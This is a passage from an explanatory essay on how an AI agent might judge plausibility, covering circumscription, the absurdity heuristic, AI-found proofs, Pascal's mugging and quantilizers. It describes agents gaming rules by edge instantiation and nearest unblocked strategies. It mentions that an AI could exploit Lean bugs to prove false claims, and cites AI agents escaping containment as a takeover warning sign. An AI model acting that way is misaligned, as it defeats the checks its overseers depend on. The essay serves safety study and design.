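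John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wanted to write common sense down as sentences of logic. *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) uses the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The rule that a rowboat can carry people across is wrong if the oars or rowlocks are missing, if something is broken, or if the oars don't fit. However long the list gets, somebody can think of another requirement. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

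McCarthy discusses an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. He imagines someone who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. When told there is no bridge, the solver suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. After hearing the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. Most people can see that these responses miss the point of the puzzle without being given a list of exclusions.

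Rules about plausibility also get some cases wrong. The rule against machines that put out more energy than they take in needed an exception for heat pumps, and the rule against overly generous offers needed an exception for free cheese.

McCarthy's solution was a form of *default reasoning*, in which an agent draws a conclusion and withdraws it if it learns of an exception. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because whatever follows from a set of facts still follows when someone adds another fact. McCarthy's method, *circumscription*, assumes that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the known facts. If P is the property, the agent may use any statement of this form:

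If the known facts stay true when Φ replaces P, and everything that is Φ is P, then everything that is P is Φ.

Φ can be any property. Let P mean "prevents the crossing", and suppose the agent knows of no obstacles. It tries a Φ that is true of nothing. The known facts stay true, and everything that is Φ is trivially P, so the agent concludes that everything that is P is Φ, which means that nothing prevents the crossing. If the agent then learns that a leak prevents the crossing, this Φ no longer fits the facts. The agent has to try a Φ that is true of the leak, and it now concludes that the leak is the only obstacle. It no longer concludes that the boat would work.

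A plausibility criterion could require the agent to reject a machine with more output than input unless another source supplied energy. The agent wouldn't need a list of exceptions, because it could accept a heat pump once it learned that the pump also draws heat from outdoors.

This is only a partial answer. Readers of a puzzle can assume that its author has mentioned everything relevant, but McCarthy noted that someone standing by a real river should treat a conclusion based on that assumption only as a hypothesis. A man selling a boat, for example, may have chosen not to mention a leak.

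Defaults can also conflict. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, but Richard Nixon was both. Similarly, most employers who advertise a job intend to pay the wage, but most who advertise construction work at $960 an hour probably do not. A programmer would have to decide which default takes priority.

Probabilities could settle some of these conflicts, but McCarthy thought people first need to picture an ordinary crossing, with no bridge and no sea monster, before they consider how likely either one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) reports that probabilistic methods were clearly preferable for many applications by the end of the 1980s, but that people also leave things out of their plans for reasons other than low probability. Someone planning a trip to the airport may ignore an earthquake because it would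 be abnormal, because nobody would blame them for not expecting it, because further thought would take too long, or because they are lazy. Probably nobody has disentangled these reasons. Default reasoning therefore gives an agent a way to respond to an exception, but doesn't settle how hard it should look for one.

### Stones from the sky

Many educated Europeans in the eighteenth century did not believe that stones fell from the sky. After people saw one fall at Lucé in France in 1768, a committee that included the chemist Antoine Lavoisier examined it and concluded that it was an ordinary stone struck by lightning. In 1790 the mayor and hundreds of residents of another French district signed a statement that stones had fallen there, and a scientist pitied them for certifying a folk tale.

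The scholars had some good reasons for doubt. Astronomers knew of no small rocks in space, and many of the "thunderstones" that country people kept were fossils or prehistoric axes. As with Jaynes's telepathy experiment, repetition added little evidence, because people in every village knew the same stories.

Better evidence came from work that folklore could not easily have influenced. In 1794 the physicist Ernst Chladni argued in a book that such stones came from space. In 1802 the chemist Edward Howard reported that stones from falls in different countries contained nickel and resembled one another more than they resembled local rocks. In April 1803 thousands of stones fell near L'Aigle in Normandy. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot questioned witnesses in many villages and mapped the stones, which covered an ellipse about ten kilometres long. He found that nobody had seen such rocks there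 before. After his report, most scholars accepted that stones fall from the sky.

An agent following Kaczmarek's rule in 1770 could have ignored stones falling from the sky as outlandish, because they happened only in models that scholars scarcely believed. That would have been a mistake, but Biot's evidence could later have corrected it.

### When does "absurd" mean false?

A few weeks before his post about the mugger, Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, described a habit he called the *absurdity heuristic*. People judge an event improbable when it doesn't resemble what usually happens, as when an egg unscrambles itself. This is often sensible, but he identified three situations in which it misleads them:

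- They know a law that should override appearances. Most things fall when released, but anyone who can calculate the forces on a helium balloon should expect it to rise.
- They have other abstract information, such as statistics, but reject it because the conclusion sounds wrong.
- They are predicting something that changes too much for appearances to be a good guide, such as technology fifty years from now.

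In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced fraud charges after his company sold shares on the promise that people would soon send speech across the Atlantic. His accusers called his statements absurd. Two years later, engineers sent speech from Virginia to Paris.

Yudkowsky claimed that over the last few centuries, people who called predictions absurd did worse than if they had said "I don't know". A commenter objected that he had chosen his examples from predictions that sounded absurd but came true; most of those that failed have been forgotten.

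Another commenter supposed that when people call a prediction absurd, they are right 90% of the time. If so, how well they do depends on their confidence. Suppose a forecaster gives ten predictions the same probability, and one comes true. The second column shows the probability the forecaster gave to that exact set of results, so higher is better.

| Probability given to each prediction | Probability of what happened |
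|---|---|
| 1 in 2 ("I don't know") | 0.00098 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.039 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0091 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00099 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 |

Someone who takes "absurd" to mean a 1 in 100 chance is overconfident but still does about nine times better than someone who says "I don't know". At 1 in 1,000 the advantage is almost gone, and at 1 in a million the forecaster does about a thousand times worse than someone who says "I don't know". So a feeling of absurdity can be useful evidence, but it doesn't justify the tiny probabilities needed to resist Pascal's mugger.

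Everyone has to rely on intuitions about plausibility at some point. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, the blogger Scott Alexander defended his mockery of a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as long as Ireland. He could have calculated that it would cost ten times its budget, but that would prove nothing if the Saudis could build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could have checked their past projects, but the Saudis might be hiding a new technology. Eventually he would have to dismiss a possibility without further argument.

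Alexander suggests three modest remedies. People can record their predictions to find out how often things they call absurd turn out to be true. They can occasionally research something they feel sure about. They can also ask why a claim came to their attention, as Alexander did when he wondered why the Saudi government would back a project that couldn't work. A programmer could have an agent do the first two, for instance by checking one in every hundred claims it dismisses. This would gradually reveal a bad rule, though perhaps too late to help an inventor like de Forest.

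People can also decide in advance what would change their minds. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago most of his colleagues thought an AI takeover in their lifetimes was science fiction. They said there would be warning signs first, such as AI agents escaping containment, hacking websites together and solving famous mathematical problems. All of these have since happened. People who named them as reasons to reconsider can't consistently keep dismissing the idea as absurd, even though these events don't prove that a takeover is coming.

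### Aaronson's ten signs

Aaronson had earlier written a checklist for a narrower kind of claim. Mathematicians often receive supposed solutions to famous problems, and most are wrong. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (Aaronson, 2008), he explained how he decided in ten minutes whether a paper was worth reading. The signs, in shortened form, are:

1. The authors didn't use TeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics.
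2. They don't understand the question.
3. Their approach seems to prove something much stronger, perhaps even something false, and they don't discuss it.
4. It conflicts with a known impossibility result that they don't mention.
5. They claim a proof at the start but only a plausible argument by the end.
6. They go straight into technical details without a new idea.
7. They don't build on earlier work.
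8. They spend a lot of space on standard material.
9. They dwell on practical or philosophical consequences.
10. Their methods seem too weak for the problem.

In a comment, Aaronson added an eleventh sign: the paper doesn't discuss what stopped earlier attempts and how the new approach gets past it.

A program could check for TeX, but most of the other signs require an expert's judgement. Aaronson called the tenth sign the hardest to apply, though often the decisive one. Even people who know the subject disagree about particular papers. One commenter thought signs 6, 7 and 10 applied to a celebrated and correct 2002 paper that gave a fast method for testing whether a number is prime. Aaronson disagreed, because he saw a big new idea in the paper and serious use of earlier work.

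Some of the signs also work only if authors don't try to avoid them. Aaronson estimated that the lack of TeX caught at least 60% of wrong claims of a breakthrough. If, say, only 1% of correct claims lacked it, the odds of being right were 60 times worse for a paper without TeX. Anyone can now have a language model typeset a bad proof, so a program that checked for TeX would catch very few bad proofs.

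### The proofs of 2026

The *Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture* is about polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if the value of such a polynomial varies enough, changing some single variable must have a noticeable effect on average, however many variables there are. They had shown that if the conjecture is true, quantum computers cannot be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about random data, where speed is measured by how much of the data they need to read.

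In 2019 the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a claimed proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson wrote a blog post about it, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, but Keller and Klein retracted the proof after a colleague found an apparently fatal flaw in one step.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that an AI system running a non-public Anthropic model had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system found the proof on the third day of a run, building on ideas from several earlier researchers. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), but he believed it because Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, had accepted it and other experts had read and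 understood it. Neither reason is on his checklist, which covers only what a reader can tell from the text.

Other correct proofs from that autumn show some of the warning signs. In October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quoted the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper almost unreadable. It used earlier results without explaining why they still applied despite known impossibility results, which comes close to signs 4 and 11, and many of its citations were irrelevant. A reader who relied on the checklist might have put the paper aside after ten minutes, but Aaronson noted that the proof had a Lean certificate.

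In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that a quantity called the permanent is much harder to compute than the similar-looking determinant. Both proofs take a difficult new step and then end with diagonalization, which Aaronson (2026) called "the oldest trick in the book" in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. He couldn't yet explain how the proofs avoided one obstacle that might have been expected to stop them. Someone reading quickly could have counted signs 10 and 11 against both papers.

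Experts' opinions have also been unreliable. Many of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident that the fastest possible method for multiplying two n × n matrices would take time that grows roughly as n². OpenAI proved that the exponent is 9/4. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never seen a strong argument for 2. If his colleagues had used their confidence as a criterion, they would have rejected a correct proof.

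Aaronson offered the checklist to help busy people decide what to read, at a time when almost nobody wrote proofs that a computer could check. He never offered it as a test of truth, and wrote that a paper could show several signs and still be right, or show none and be wrong.

A Lean certificate is now a better test of a claimed proof. When an Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) observed that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one had been wrong. He now also assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise. In 2008 he deliberately ignored who wrote a paper because he was worried about elitism.

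A plausibility criterion should be able to accept a claim that surprises everyone, without needing a person to judge whether the argument for it sounds right. Lean does this, but only for claims that people can state in formal logic and prove. It can't certify the mugger's claim about his powers or an honest employer's offer of an unusually good job.

### A pint for humanity's future

Balfour's mugger, who wants a pint in a pub, gives an agent even less to object to, because none of his claims is outlandish. He appeals to research on *existential risk* (threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects).

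The following numbers are invented to show how his argument works. If a billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, the future contains

10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶ lives

Suppose buying the pint has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of preventing extinction, perhaps because the man stays longer and inspires someone at the next table to study asteroids. Buying it then saves ten lives in expectation, which makes it about 10,000 times better than spending the five dollars on a malaria net.

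Most of the criteria give an agent little reason to refuse. The story breaks no law of physics, and the man's motive is obvious, since he wants a drink. The chance is twice Monton's threshold, so the agent has to count it. Kaczmarek's rule doesn't exclude it, because it doesn't depend on an unlikely model of the world. A language model would probably rate each sentence as plausible. Even if the agent's utility is capped at a trillion lives, the pint is worth about as much as a malaria net. Only Smith's rule lets the agent ignore the possibility that a pint saves humanity, because that would need a long explanation.

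The pint could also cause extinction, for instance by distracting a future asteroid researcher, but as with the original mugger, the two chances are unlikely to balance exactly. A more useful reply is that the agent could spend the money on something better. Suppose the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity this century is one in a million, and that a $100 million survey would halve it. Five dollars pays for one part in 20 million of the survey, so it reduces the chance of extinction by

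(5 × 10⁻⁷) / (2 × 10⁷) = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴

With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, that is worth 250 lives, or 25 times as much as the pint. An agent that maximises expected utility should therefore refuse the man and pay for the survey.

This protects the agent from the man in the pub, but the same reasoning would still decide how it spends its money. A tiny chance of affecting the far future could outweigh every ordinary need. Whether that is a mistake depends on how good the evidence is. Astronomers can count the asteroids a survey finds and calculate their orbits, but nobody has any way to estimate the chance that a pint will save humanity. Rethink Priorities argues for rounding down imprecise probabilities, which would separate the two cases. A programmer would need a way to measure precision, because the man can always quote an exact number.

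### Searching for the gap in a rule

An agent can also get into trouble without a mugger, by searching for the best option itself. Suppose it has to invest $10,000 in whichever of a million funds promises the highest return, and 10,000 of the funds are frauds. The programmer adds a written test that catches 99.9% of the frauds and passes all the honest funds, so ten frauds remain among 990,010 funds.

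Someone picking one of these funds at random would have about a 1 in 99,000 chance of choosing a fraud. But if the frauds promise higher returns than any honest fund can, an agent that looks for the highest promised return will choose a fraud every time. AI safety researchers call this problem *edge instantiation*. The option that scores highest on a stated goal is often an extreme one, where the goal no longer matches what the programmer wanted.

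Suppose the programmer discovers that the chosen fund's returns have a correlation of only 0.05 with the market, close to the figure for Madoff's fund, and bans all funds with a correlation below 0.1. The agent then chooses a fraudulent fund with a correlation of 0.11. When a rule blocks the agent's preferred option, the agent switches to the most similar option that the rule still allows, known as the *nearest unblocked strategy*. McCarthy's puzzle solver did the same when he gave up on the bridge and suggested a helicopter.

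Even a proof checker might accept an invalid proof. Aaronson notes that bugs in Lean have in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs to prove something false, though he sees no sign that this is happening.

One reply is that the programmer should make the agent search less hard. In *Quantilizers* (2016), the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that improves on ordinary behaviour without looking for the single best action. A *quantilizer* works in four steps:

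1. Start with a probability distribution over the actions an ordinary person might take.
2. Rank those actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution. If q is 0.01, this is the best 1%, measured by probability.
4. Choose an action at random from that fraction, keeping the actions' relative probabilities.

Let γ(a) be the ordinary probability of an action a. The quantilizer's probability of choosing a is at most γ(a) / q. If c(a) is the cost of the action, and no cost is below zero, then

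expected cost ≤ sum of [γ(a) / q] × c(a) = (1/q) × ordinary expected cost

This limit holds even if the programmer doesn't know which actions are harmful. In the investment example, suppose ordinary people choose at random from the funds that passed the test and lose the full $10,000 if they choose a fraud. Their expected loss is about 10 cents.

| q | Greatest chance of choosing a fraud | Greatest expected loss |
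|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 100,000 | about $0.10 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 10,000 | about $1 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 1,000 | about $10 |
| 0.001 | about 1 in 100 | about $100 |
| 0.00001 | almost certain | about $10,000 |

When q is 0.01, the agent chooses from the 9,900 funds that promise the highest returns, including all ten frauds. Lowering q to 0.00001 leaves it with only about ten funds to choose from, all of them frauds.

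A quantilizer also resists the mugger, however much he promises. If one ordinary person in a million would give him five dollars, an agent with q = 0.01 pays him at most one time in 10,000. A bigger promise can move paying to the top of the agent's ranking, but it can't raise this limit. The agent can still accept the warlord's offer. If 10% of people would play her game and the agent ranks playing first, its top 1% is all playing, so it always plays.

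All of this depends on harmful actions being much rarer than q in the ordinary distribution. If one person in 100 would fall for a certain fraud, an agent with q at 0.01 might fall for it every time. The limit also applies to each choice separately, so an agent with a one in 1,000 chance of choosing a fraud each time has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 independent choices.

The actions must also be as safe for the agent to take as they are for people. One person withdrawing their savings does no harm, but a million copies of an agent doing so on the same morning could cause the bank to fail.

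Finally, the distribution has to include the good actions. If only one person in a billion would think of a valuable invention, a quantilizer with q set to 0.01 has at most a one in ten million chance of choosing it. Lowering q raises that chance but also raises the limit on expected harm.
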